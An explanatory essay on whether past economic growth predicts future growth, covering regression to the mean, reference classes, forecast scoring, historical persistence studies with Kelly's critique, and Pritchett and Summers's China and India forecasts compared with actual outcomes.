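# Past success as a guide to economic futures, and how to judge long-run forecasts

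## The question, four answers to it, and how a forecast is scored

An economy has grown at 9 percent a year for thirty years. How fast should a forecaster expect it to grow over the next thirty?

Long-run forecasting deals with such questions over horizons of ten years or more. The nearest real case is China, where income per person rose by about 8 percent a year from 1977 to 2010. Similar questions arise about institutions and technologies with impressive records. In each case the forecaster has to decide how much the record counts as evidence about later decades. Someone also has to find a way to check the forecast, even though nobody can score a forecast for 2060 before 2060.

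### Level, growth rate and cause

"Past success" can mean an economy's income per person (its level), how fast that income rises each year after inflation (its growth rate), or whatever produced either one, such as good schools or a stable government. Someone who asks whether success will last may therefore be asking whether a rich country will stay rich, whether a fast-growing one will keep growing fast, or whether good schools and stable government will last.

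The answers differ a good deal. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, measured all three with correlations, where 1 means the earlier figures predict the later ones perfectly and 0 means they are no help. Across countries, the correlation between income per person in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92, but the correlation between growth rates in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. Most of the national characteristics that economists use to explain growth, such as education and political stability, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from decade to decade.

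Countries' relative income levels can stay stable while their growth rates do not, because the gaps in level are so wide. A country with a tenth of its neighbour's income that grows at 4.5 percent a year while the neighbour grows at 2 percent needs about 95 years to catch up. If its faster growth ends after ten years, it has moved from a tenth of the neighbour's income to about an eighth, and the ranking is unchanged.

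National characteristics such as good schooling are hard to credit with setting a country's growth rate, because growth is far less steady than they are. Easterly and colleagues left two explanations open. Shocks such as swings in export prices may outweigh the effect of national characteristics on growth, even over a decade. Or worldwide technology may set the long-run growth rate for every country, while national characteristics determine how rich each country is relative to the leaders. Under the second explanation, a reform brings fast growth only until the country reaches its new relative income level, and growth then slows even though the reform is still in force. Two of the same economists, Pritchett and Summers, later leaned toward this explanation in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), writing that a country's lasting features seem to affect its level of income more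 than its growth over the medium and long run.

### Compounding

Small differences in growth rates matter over long periods because growth compounds. Each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth, so income after T years is the starting income multiplied by (1 + growth rate)^T.

Over 35 years, an income of 10,000 dollars grows to about 20,000 dollars at 2 percent a year, 39,500 at 4 percent and 106,800 at 7 percent. If a forecaster expects 4 percent growth and the actual rate is 2 percent, the forecast is wrong by only 200 dollars after the first year, but after 35 years it is almost double the actual income.

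### How much of a lead to carry forward

A simple formula covers a whole range of forecasts:

forecast = mean + b × (past rate − mean)

The mean is average growth across countries, and b, the persistence coefficient, is the share of a country's past lead or lag that the forecaster expects to remain. Pritchett and Summers estimated the historical mean at about 2 percent a year and b at around 0.3 for forecasts one decade ahead. The economy that grew at 9 percent was 7 points above that mean, and b determines how much of that lead the forecast keeps.

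| b | Forecast growth rate | Income after ten years, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full extrapolation) | 2 + 1 × 7 = 9 percent | 23,700 |
| 0.3 | 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1 percent | 14,900 |
| 0 (full return to the mean) | 2 + 0 × 7 = 2 percent | 12,200 |

Any b below 1 implies regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by results nearer the average. Luck in the measured record is enough to produce it. Suppose that a country's growth in a decade is the sum of a lasting part and a part due to good or bad luck, such as a jump in the price of its exports. The countries that grow fastest in any decade will tend to have both a good lasting part and good luck. In the next decade they keep the lasting part, but their luck is drawn afresh. On average their growth falls back, although nothing about them has got worse, and growth in the slowest countries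 rises for the same reason. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the same point about firms in *Intuitive Prediction*. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will, as a group, look somewhat disappointing this year.

They also drew from it the general rule that the less predictable an outcome is, the closer a forecast should be to the average of similar cases. If past results had no bearing on later ones, the best guess would be the same for every case. Only perfect predictability would justify a forecast as extreme as the past record. People, including experts, tend to break this rule and match how extreme a forecast is to the strength of their impression.

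Easterly and colleagues showed that, in the simple model of a lasting part plus luck, b equals the variance of the lasting part across countries divided by the total variance. With b at 0.3, the best guess is that 2.1 points of the 7-point lead are lasting and 4.9 are luck.

In the model, a longer record deserves more weight because good and bad luck partly cancel across decades. A record of n decades deserves a weight of n × b / (1 + (n − 1) × b), which for three decades and a b of 0.3 comes to 0.56. The forecast for the 9 percent economy then rises from 4.1 to 5.9 percent. In the data, longer records help less than this formula suggests. When Pritchett and Summers tried records of ten, fifteen and twenty years, the longer ones predicted better in the 1980s and worse more recently, and the average coefficient was still only 0.33. A likely reason is that the "lasting" part of growth changes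 too. Economists call a lasting change in the process behind a trend a structural break, and a longer record is more likely to contain one.

### Why the past should count at all, and which past

All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what argument could support that assumption, a question now known as the problem of induction. He reasoned that pure logic cannot support it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Bread that has always nourished us, for example, might fail to do so tomorrow. Experience cannot support it either, because the argument that the future will resemble the past since it always has already assumes the point in question.

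Hume thought that habit, not reasoning, leads people from past cases to the next one, but he did not conclude that they should stop learning from experience. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reviews later replies, including one that tries to show only that the conclusion is probable, which is less than Hume demanded. The problem gives economic forecasters no reason to prefer one value of b to another. A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that the growth rate will stay the same, while one who uses 0.3 assumes the same of the coefficient, which also comes from past decades.

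Hume also remarked that all arguments from experience rest on similarity. This creates a more practical difficulty, because any economy resembles many others in different ways. A forecaster who wants a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases, first has to choose that set, which is called the reference class.

The forecast for an economy that has just completed twenty years of growth above 6 percent depends on which past cases we compare it with. Pritchett and Summers list 28 spells of growth above 6 percent since 1950. The median spell lasted nine years, and median growth afterward was 2.1 percent, so the boom looks overdue to end, which suggests a forecast near 2 percent. But three of those spells reached twenty years, in South Korea and Taiwan in 1982 and in China in 1997. All three economies kept growing at more than 6 percent for most or all of the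 following decade, which suggests a forecast above 6 percent.

Neither class is the correct one. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. A broad class gives a better estimate of the range of outcomes but may mix cases too different to compare, while a narrow class contains more similar cases but fewer of them. Three economies are very few, particularly when all of them are in East Asia and two passed the mark in the same year. Treating probability as personal belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a version of it arises under every leading interpretation of probability, including the subjective one.

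### Four answers

Forecasters who extend the trend keep b at or near 1, because they consider an economy's own record the best evidence of what it can do. Those who expect regression to the mean start from the average of comparable cases and move far from it only for a specific reason. Others trust a record only when they know what caused it and have reason to think the cause will last. Sceptics doubt that anyone can forecast an economy decades ahead, whatever the method.

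### How to score a forecast

The dispute can go on forever unless the parties make forecasts that events can prove right or wrong. "The boom will fade" is too vague for that. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a clairvoyance test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*: a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Income per person at constant prices will grow by less than 5 percent a year on average from 2027 to 2037" nearly passes. It passes fully once the forecaster names the statistics that will decide it, because statistical offices revise their figures for years.

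The chance that such a statement proves true depends heavily on its date. A forecaster who predicts the end of a boom without giving a date will probably be right eventually. If a boom has a 5 percent chance of ending in any one year, the chance that it ends within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 percent, and within twenty-five years it is 72 percent.

A forecast also needs a numerical probability. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30 percent chance of success, which they reported to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something more hopeful (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

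One outcome seldom shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a slowdown an 80 percent chance and growth holds up, the forecast could still have been right, because an outcome with a 20 percent chance happens one time in five. Over many forecasts, an observer can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen.

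Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, since a forecaster can get it by quoting the base rate every time. The usual remedy comes from meteorology, where people had argued for more than half a century over what made a forecast good. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now carries his name. For a yes-or-no question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; square the gap, and average the squares over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Some authors add the squared gap for the opposite outcome as well, which doubles every score and leaves the ranking alone.)

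Suppose ten economies are booming, and three forecasters give a probability that each economy will slow down within the decade. Eight of the economies then slow down in that time.

- One gave the base rate, 80 percent, to all ten. The score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.
- Another expected the booms to continue and gave 10 percent to all ten. The score is (8 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.65.
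- The last gave 90 percent to the eight that slowed and 40 percent to the two that did not. The score is (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.04.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

The 0.16 in the example is a baseline forecast, the result of a simple rule that anyone could apply without special knowledge. Only a forecaster who beats it has shown skill. For growth rates, the natural baselines are "same trend" and "world average", and the measure can be the size of the miss. If the 9 percent economy goes on to grow at 5 percent, extrapolation misses by 4 points, the world average by 3, and the forecast with b at 0.3 by 0.9. Such baselines are harder to beat than they look. In the earlier forecasting project that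 Tetlock and colleagues build on, experts had trouble beating them even over one to five years.

Waiting thirty years for each result is impractical, so researchers also test forecasting rules on the past. The test is fair only if it is out-of-sample, meaning that the data used to check the rule were not used to find it. In a hindcast, the tester fits the rule to what people could have known at some past date, then compares its forecasts with what followed. Easterly and colleagues found that growth in the rich countries of the OECD was highly correlated between the 1960s and the 1970s, but that the correlation between the 1970s and the 1980s was zero. An analyst in 1980, who had only the first result, could have taken it as proof that fast-growing rich countries keep growing fast.

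Hindcasts also have weaknesses. The tester knows how history turned out and may unintentionally choose a rule that suits it. Long horizons also leave few separate trials. The years since 1950 contain only two full, non-overlapping 35-year periods. Each has data for more than a hundred countries, but those countries went through the same oil shocks and financial crises, so they are not fully separate trials.

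## The case for extending a trend

The best argument for extending trends is that doing so would have worked in the richest countries for more than a century. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since the late nineteenth century. Income moved far from that path because of the Depression and the Second World War, but later returned close to it. Pritchett and Summers write that every economist knows about this long-run stability in rich countries, and that a chart of the American data has served as the cover of a textbook on growth.

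### A forecast for Denmark

Pritchett and Summers also give an example in which simple extrapolation does extremely well. Suppose that a forecaster during the First World War knew only two things about Denmark. Income per person was 3,891 dollars (in 1990 international dollars, which allow for price differences between countries), and it had grown by 1.90 percent a year from 1890 to 1916. The forecaster extends that rate for 94 years, to 2010, with growth compounding continuously:

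3,891 × e^(0.0190 × 94) = 23,212

Actual Danish income in 2010 was 23,513 dollars. Pritchett and Summers put the forecast's error at less than 1 percent, but it is about 1.3 percent by their own figures. The forecaster would have come very close without foreseeing the Second World War, the welfare state or the computer. Extrapolation is attractive mainly because the forecaster doesn't need a theory of why Denmark grew. A past growth rate already reflects the causes at work, including those nobody has identified.

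The exact match is partly luck. Pritchett and Summers date the starting income to 1910 in their text, but their formula counts from 1916. If the 3,891 dollars is the income for 1910, the trend covers 100 years and the forecast is about 26,000 dollars, which is 11 percent too high but would still be good for a forecast over a century.

A more serious difficulty is that Denmark had been growing at almost the world average, so every rule gives nearly the same answer. With the average at 2 percent, as in the formula for carrying forward part of a country's lead or lag, the forecasts for 2010 are:

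| Rule | Growth rate | Forecast for 2010 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend (b = 1) | 1.90 percent | 23,200 | 1 percent too low |
| Keep 0.3 of the gap (b = 0.3) | 1.97 percent | 24,800 | 5 percent too high |
| World average (b = 0) | 2.00 percent | 25,500 | 8 percent too high |

Extrapolation does best for Denmark, but the margin is too small to mean much for a single country, especially one chosen from among those that stayed rich. Denmark and the United States are both weak tests because both have grown at close to 2 percent a year, which is near the average. Extrapolation and regression to the mean give very different forecasts only for a country whose growth starts far from the average. Over 94 years, growth of 9 percent multiplies income about 4,700 times, while growth of 2 percent multiplies it less than 7 times. Pritchett and Summers conclude that extrapolation succeeds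 for Denmark only because Danish growth was near the mean, and that regression to the mean nearly always forecasts better when the two rules disagree.

The Danish case does support extrapolation in one respect. A forecaster in 1916 could not have looked up a world average growth rate, because economists calculated such figures much later. When a forecaster has no good reference class, a country's own long record may be the best guide available.

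Defenders of fast-growing economies also point to their steadiness. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or asiaphobia* (2014), a reply to Pritchett and Summers, compared China and India with the United States from 1980 to 2014. Output fell in the United States in five of those years but never in China or India, although growth in both of those countries varied slightly more from year to year.

An unbroken run of growth is weaker evidence of future growth than it seems. An economy that normally grows at 9 percent can lose 8 points of growth in a bad year and still expand, while one that normally grows at 2 percent shrinks if it loses more than 2. China and India avoided contractions mostly because their trend growth was so high, which is of little help in predicting how long those trends would last.

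### Wealth over centuries

Evidence on countries' wealth goes back much further than evidence on their growth. In "Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?", Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) used technology as a stand-in for income, because there are no income figures for most of the period since then. They recorded which technologies people used in the areas of more than a hundred present-day countries in 1000 BC, in 0 AD and in 1500, before European colonisation. Their list for the two early dates has 12 basic technologies, including writing, wheeled vehicles and iron weapons, and their list for 1500 has 24, including paper, the magnetic compass and field artillery. They averaged the results within five sectors, such as transport and agriculture, and then across the sectors to give each country a score between 0 and 1.

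Countries with high scores at one date tended to have high scores at the next. The correlation between the scores for 1000 BC and 1500 was 0.69. Countries with high scores in 1500 also tended to be richer in 2002. The highest possible score was associated with almost five times the income of the lowest, but the scores accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in income across countries (measured in logarithms, so that equal ratios count equally).

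The biggest exceptions were the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their territories had some of the lowest scores in 1500, but they are now among the richest countries. European settlers largely replaced the earlier inhabitants there, while some of the more prosperous regions that Europeans colonised fell behind. Advantages may therefore persist among peoples more than in places.

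In *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, Putterman and Weil (2008) collected the data needed to check this. For each of 165 countries, they estimated where the ancestors of today's population lived in 1500. In Malaysia, for example, 60 percent of that ancestry comes from Malaysia, 27 percent from China, 7.5 percent from India and the rest from Indonesia and the Philippines. For populations of mixed descent, they used genetic studies where they could, because people's own accounts of their origins can be inaccurate. In Costa Rica, 86.5 percent of residents describe themselves as of Spanish origin, but the Spanish share of ancestry is 61 percent according to genetic evidence.

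Putterman and Weil then replaced the history of each territory with the average history of its people's ancestors. They did this for two measures of early development:

- Experience of organised states between AD 1 and 1500 accounted for 6 percent of the variation in income in 2000 when they used the history of the territory, and 22 percent when they used the history of the ancestors.
- The number of years since people took up farming accounted for 8 percent by territory and 24 percent by ancestry.

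Both links remained after they allowed for latitude, climate, access to the sea and location in Eurasia.

The same adjustment had an even larger effect on the technology scores. When Comin and colleagues weighted the scores for 1500 by ancestry, the scores accounted for 50 percent of the variation in income, up from 18 percent. The highest score was now associated with 26 times the income of the lowest. Western Europe was 13.3 times as rich as sub-Saharan Africa in 2002, and the difference in their scores for 1500 corresponds to an income ratio of 7.6, which is 78 percent of the gap in logarithms.

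None of these figures establishes a cause. People usually attribute the gap between Europe and Africa to the slave trade, colonial rule and events since independence. The 78 percent figure is compatible with those explanations, because a technological lead in 1500 may have helped determine who colonised whom. Putterman and Weil suggest that migrants brought skills, culture or institutions with them, but they could not tell which mattered. They also point out that Africans reached countries such as Haiti and Jamaica as slaves, which may itself help explain why those countries are poor.

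Comin and colleagues compared sectors within the same country, after removing each country's average score at each date. Countries that were relatively advanced in one sector tended to stay relatively advanced in it, a pattern that is hard to explain by their general advantages. Comin and colleagues think that older technologies make newer ones cheaper to adopt, as when skill in clockmaking helped people build precise factory machines.

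These results are much less impressive as forecasts. The 50 percent figure depends on knowing who would migrate where after 1500, which nobody could have known at the time. Without that knowledge, the figure is 18 percent. The scores for 1000 BC accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in modern income, or 12 percent with the ancestry adjustment, and even the adjusted link disappeared once Comin and colleagues allowed for geography. The answer to the question in their title is therefore mostly no. They consider their results more useful for understanding today's technology gaps than for predicting how those gaps will change.

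The order among the most advanced civilisations was not stable either, as their average scores show.

| Civilisation | 1000 BC | 0 AD | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

A forecaster who extended the ranking of 1000 BC would have expected the Middle East to lead in 1500 and western Europe to come last. Much of the overall persistence comes from the wide gap between these four civilisations and most of the rest of the world. *Another, Simpler Look*, which challenges the findings of Comin and colleagues, similarly finds that regional rankings and early advantages lasted only for limited periods, based on data on eight to eleven world regions over as much as ten thousand years.

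### Kelly's objection

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly doubts that many studies of this kind have found anything, arguing that they overstate their evidence because neighbouring places resemble each other. Belgium and the Netherlands, for example, are both rich today and both had advanced technology in 1500. A study that counts them as two separate confirmations of the link between technology and wealth is largely counting the same evidence twice.

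Researchers usually judge such a link by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. When observations are independent, chance alone produces a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 only about 5 percent of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5, which look like overwhelming evidence.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, a later version of the work, ran a simulation to see how resemblance between neighbours affects these numbers. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random numbers, one standing for a historical variable and the other for a modern outcome. They generated the two sets independently, so neither affected the other, but within each set nearby towns had similar numbers. Then they measured the link between the two sets in the ordinary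 way and repeated the exercise many times.

The t-statistic exceeded 2 in 38 percent of the simulations, 3 in 21 percent and 4 in 8 percent. A researcher with these data would have to require a t-statistic of 4.4 to keep false alarms to 5 percent, because 250 similar neighbours contain far less information than 250 independent towns. The variance of the average across the towns was about 20 times what it would have been with independent towns, so for estimating that average the 250 towns were worth only about 12 independent ones.

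Broad geographical patterns add to the problem. Many characteristics change steadily from north to south or differ between continents, so any two of them will tend to be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) checked 25 published studies and found that accounting for such patterns typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

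Conley and Kelly retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. After they added simple controls for region or location, about a third of the results were no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. When they used more flexible geographical controls and a method that treats each large block of neighbouring places as one observation, only two of the 30 remained significant.

This method is strict and will miss some real effects. It usually divides the data into just four blocks, so a researcher needs a t-statistic of 3.2 to reach the 5 percent level. Conley and Kelly accept that a result that fails their test may still be true. They write that the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

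Their retest has only a limited bearing on the two studies of ancestry and technology. They did not include Putterman and Weil, and from Comin and colleagues they tested only the link between modern income and technology in 1000 BC. It failed, but Comin and colleagues had already found it fragile. (Conley and Kelly also give the original result a probability of 0.002 of arising by chance, while the regression they cite has a t-statistic of 1.87, which implies about 0.06.)

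The stronger link with 1500 has passed only milder tests. When Comin and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, the effect shrank by about a third and had a t-statistic of 4.56. With controls for latitude and access to the sea, the t-statistic fell to 2.58. Random numbers often produced higher t-statistics than that in the simulation, so the link with 1500 may be much less certain than it first appeared.

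Some of the economists whose work Conley and Kelly retested have since developed tools for the same problem. In *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (2025) and a journal version, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026), Becker, Boll and Voth provide software for detecting and correcting an extreme form of resemblance between places that persists even over long distances. They use methods published by the econometricians Müller and Watson in 2024, and agree that such resemblance can produce spurious results. Voth had co-written a study of the long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition, one of the two studies that passed the strict test. Becker's earlier study of Protestantism and literacy did not pass. The two sides therefore now agree that the problem exists, and the dispute is about which results survive a proper correction.

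### Lasting levels and passing growth rates

Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for a historian than for a forecaster. A historian wants to know whether technology in 1500 had its own effect, apart from everything else neighbouring countries share, but a forecaster predicting which countries will be rich in thirty years can use the whole regional pattern, whatever its cause. The evidence that income levels persist over a few decades doesn't depend on ancient technology either, since it comes from income figures, which show a close match between countries' relative incomes in 1960 and 1988.

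Countries' growth rates are far less stable than their relative income levels, so someone extending a trend has much better grounds for predicting that a rich country will stay rich than that a fast-growing one will keep growing fast.

Large, lasting income gaps can arise without exceptional growth anywhere. Even if western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa had been equally rich in 1500, western Europe would have been 13 times as rich as sub-Saharan Africa by 2002 if it had grown about half a percentage point a year faster on average. Nobody could detect such a small difference in a single decade, when national growth rates typically lie about 2 points above or below the average. If an economy growing at 9 percent a year kept its lead in growth for a century, its income would rise more than 700-fold relative to that of an average economy.

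## The case for expecting fast growers to slow down

Pritchett and Summers think that forecasters should expect any country's growth to move most of the way back to the world average, and that anyone who expects otherwise should have to justify it. They base this on how weakly growth in one decade predicts growth in the next. Most forecasters instead assume that a boom will continue unless they can name something that will end it.

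### How weakly growth persists

Pritchett and Summers calculated growth in income per person for each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, then compared decades across countries. They had data on 66 countries for the earliest comparisons and 142 for the latest.

| Decades compared | Correlation | Persistence coefficient | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
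| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

The correlations between growth rates in adjacent decades are positive but low. If growth rates follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that a country with above-average growth in one decade has about a 60 percent chance of above-average growth in the next, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

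The persistence coefficient is the share of a country's lead or lag that remains. It differs slightly from the correlation because the spread of growth rates across countries changes over time.

R-squared, the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation in later growth that earlier growth accounts for. A forecaster who predicted the average growth rate for every country would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. Even with an R-squared of 0.13, the highest in the table, a forecaster who used each country's past growth would still typically be off by about 1.9 points.

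Longer periods smooth out recessions and recoveries, but past growth still predicts later growth only weakly. The coefficient ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 between adjacent twenty-year periods, and was only 0.05 between 1950–70 and 1990–2010.

Easterly and colleagues had found the same pattern two decades earlier, and they also looked further back. For 23 countries in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, they compared growth over successive thirty-year periods between 1870 and 1988 and found a correlation of about 0.1. They suggested that people think of some countries as natural fast growers largely because of a few famous cases. Five economies did very well both in 1960–73 and in 1974–88: Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana. Without them, the correlation between the two periods, already low, falls by half. (Leaving out the countries that best fit a pattern will always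 weaken it, but Easterly and colleagues also found that no small group of exceptions was hiding a stronger one.)

Bad statistics alone could produce low persistence. If a statistical office overstates a country's income in 1970, growth in the 1960s will look too high and growth in the 1970s too low. Easterly and colleagues tested for this by leaving a gap of one or more years between the periods, so they no longer shared an endpoint. If such errors were to blame, persistence should have risen, but it stayed the same or fell.

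### Why booms fade

Luck explains much of the slowdown. Easterly and colleagues measured several kinds of shock, including wars, debt crises and changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports. In the 1980s, a price gain worth 1 percent of national output a year was associated with growth 0.85 percentage points faster. They estimated that saving the entire gain and earning a 20 percent return would have raised growth by only 0.2 points, so some other response, such as investment from abroad, must have added to the effect. Wars had less effect in most countries, but Easterly and colleagues estimated that civil war reduced Uganda's annual growth by 3 points in the 1970s.

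Together, shocks accounted for about half as much of the variation in growth as policies did in the 1970s, and for more than policies did in the 1980s. The growth that Easterly and colleagues predicted from policies and other national characteristics was quite stable, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two decades, while actual growth in the same countries had a correlation of −0.05.

Shocks can also make policies look more important than they are. A large gap between the official and black-market exchange rates is a common sign of bad policy, but war and falling export prices widen it too. Once Easterly and colleagues allowed for shocks, the gap's apparent damage to growth in the 1980s shrank by half.

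A boom can also fade because the country has reached the higher relative income level that its reforms made possible. American states offer some support for this. They share most laws and policies, so by the late twentieth century most were probably close to their long-run relative incomes, and their growth rates would have differed mainly because of temporary shocks. Easterly and colleagues found that the states that grew fastest in the 1970s tended to grow more slowly than others in the 1980s.

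A boom in a poor country may end at any time if it comes from good luck, but it can continue for decades if the country is catching up from far enough behind.

### A forecast for China and India

Pritchett and Summers used these patterns to forecast growth in China and India as if they knew nothing about either country except its record. Their simplest equation comes from the growth of 142 countries in the 1990s and the 2000s:

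forecast growth = 0.023 + 0.205 × past growth

The first number is the forecast for a country that did not grow at all in the previous decade, 2.3 percent a year. The second is the persistence coefficient. China's income per person had grown by 9.74 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, so its forecast is:

0.023 + 0.205 × 0.0974 = 0.043, or 4.3 percent a year

The general formula with a world average of 2 percent and a coefficient of 0.3 gives the same answer.

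The main forecasts also allowed for each country's income, because poorer countries had recently been growing faster than richer ones. This raised forecast growth for 2013–2023 to 5.0 percent a year for China and 4.2 percent for India. If each country had instead continued at its 2000–2010 rate, China would have grown by 9.7 percent a year and India by 6.0 percent.

At constant 2013 prices and exchange rates, continued growth at the old rates would have raised the two countries' combined output by 56 trillion dollars by 2033, while the regression forecasts implied a gain of about 14 trillion. These totals aren't comparable with today's published output in current dollars, because prices and exchange rates have changed since 2013. The forecasts of real growth per person don't have that problem.

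Over the decade from 2013 to 2023, real income per person grew by 5.7 percent a year in China and 5.0 percent in India, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for China* and *Constant GDP per capita for India*. Adding 2024, the latest year in both series, leaves the averages almost unchanged, at 5.6 and 5.0 percent.

| Rule | China: forecast | China: error | India: forecast | India: error |
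|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the 2000–10 rate | 9.7 | 4.1 too high | 6.0 | 1.0 too high |
| Grow at 7 percent | 7.0 | 1.3 too high | 7.0 | 2.0 too high |
| Regression on past growth and income | 5.0 | 0.7 too low | 4.2 | 0.7 too low |
| Regression on past growth only | 4.3 | 1.4 too low | 3.5 | 1.4 too low |
| World average of 2 percent | 2.0 | 3.7 too low | 2.0 | 3.0 too low |

The regression that includes income came closest for both countries. For China, the error from extrapolation was six times as large as the regression's. Pritchett and Summers also included a scenario of 7 percent growth, which reflected the common view at the time that China would slow somewhat, and their forecast was more accurate than that too.

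For India, the regression that allowed for income was only slightly more accurate than extrapolation. Extrapolation was more accurate than the regression on past growth alone, so the advantage came from the allowance for income. Pritchett and Summers themselves described that allowance as unusually large by historical standards. In the regression for the 1990s, the relationship was weak and ran the other way, with richer countries growing faster.

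The Indian result also depends on which statistics one uses for the past. Pritchett and Summers took their 6.0 percent for 2000–10 from the data available in 2013. In the World Bank's present series, India's growth in those years was 5.0 percent, the same as in the following decade, so India may not have slowed down at all. Extrapolation still did worse in the original comparison, because a forecaster in 2013 had to use the older figure. Further revisions are likely. The World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update* (2026) notes that a February 2026 revision of India's accounts lowered the estimated size of its economy in current prices, and the growth series used for the scores predates that revision.

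The pandemic also brought growth closer to the regression forecasts. India grew by 6.1 percent a year in the first five years, slightly above even the extrapolated rate, and by 3.8 percent in the next five, which included a fall of 6.7 percent in 2020. China's growth per person had begun to slow before the pandemic, dropping from 6.8 percent in 2014 to 5.7 percent in 2019.

Pritchett and Summers also forecast growth per person for a second decade, from 2023 to 2033, of 3.3 percent a year in China and 3.9 percent in India. Both countries grew faster than that in 2024, China by 5.1 percent and India by 5.6 percent. For 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects total output to grow by 4.5 percent in China (The New Indian Express, *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%*, 2026) and by 7.0 percent in India (IANS, *IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc*, 2026). India's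 growth per person will be somewhat lower than 7 percent because its population is still rising, but it should remain well above 3.9 percent.

### How much persistence official forecasters assumed

Pritchett and Summers expected readers to object that no serious forecaster simply extends a boom, so they compared the IMF's October 2013 growth forecasts for 2014–18 with actual growth in 2003–12 across 185 countries. They found a slope of 0.48. If one country had grown 5 percentage points faster than another, the IMF typically expected it to keep 2.4 points of that lead. They then tested how well actual growth in 1993–2002 predicted actual growth in 2004–08, a similar pair of periods, and found a slope of 0.26, which would preserve only 1.3 points of the same lead.

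The IMF's economists expected regression to the mean, but apparently only about two-thirds as much as the historical data implied. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks from the two slopes, because the historical slope comes from a single pair of periods and has a standard error of 0.13. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

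The IMF also did well on China. It forecast growth per person of 6.5 percent a year for 2014–18, and the World Bank's figures give 6.4 percent. For India it forecast 5.1 percent, and growth was 6.1 percent. Pritchett and Summers had warned of the opposite error, forecasts that were too high. Their own ten-year forecasts, which averaged 5.0 percent for China and 4.2 percent for India, were further from actual growth over those five years. Forecasters who follow an economy closely may well know enough about the next few years to beat a simple rule, but that knowledge becomes less useful over longer periods.

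Forecasts for longer periods have been less accurate. Pritchett and Summers cite a 2012 forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that income per person would grow by 6.6 percent a year in China and 6.7 percent in India from 2011 to 2030. Up to 2024, growth averaged 5.8 percent in China and 4.9 percent in India. To meet the forecast, China would now have to grow by about 8.3 percent a year until 2030, and India by about 10.6 percent.

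### Sudden stops

A coefficient of 0.3 describes the average country, and few slow down as smoothly as it implies. In Brazil, for example, income per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then did not grow from 1980 to 2002.

A forecaster who extended Brazil's trend in 1980 would have expected income to triple by 2002. One who assumed regression to the mean, with a coefficient of 0.3, would still have forecast growth of about 3 percent a year, enough to nearly double income, but Brazil went those 22 years without growth. Many people in 1980 could see that the economy had problems, but Pritchett and Summers say that nobody was predicting such a long stagnation. They suspect that the statistical methods available at the time would have put the chance of it close to zero.

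They conclude that growth rates in developing countries often change abruptly. To find these breaks, they used a method that Pritchett had developed with Kar and other colleagues. It statistically identifies the years that best divide a country's record into periods of at least eight years with different growth rates, then discards small changes. For example, a slowdown that follows a speed-up counts only if growth falls by at least 3 percentage points. By this test, France and the United States have no breaks, while Argentina has four.

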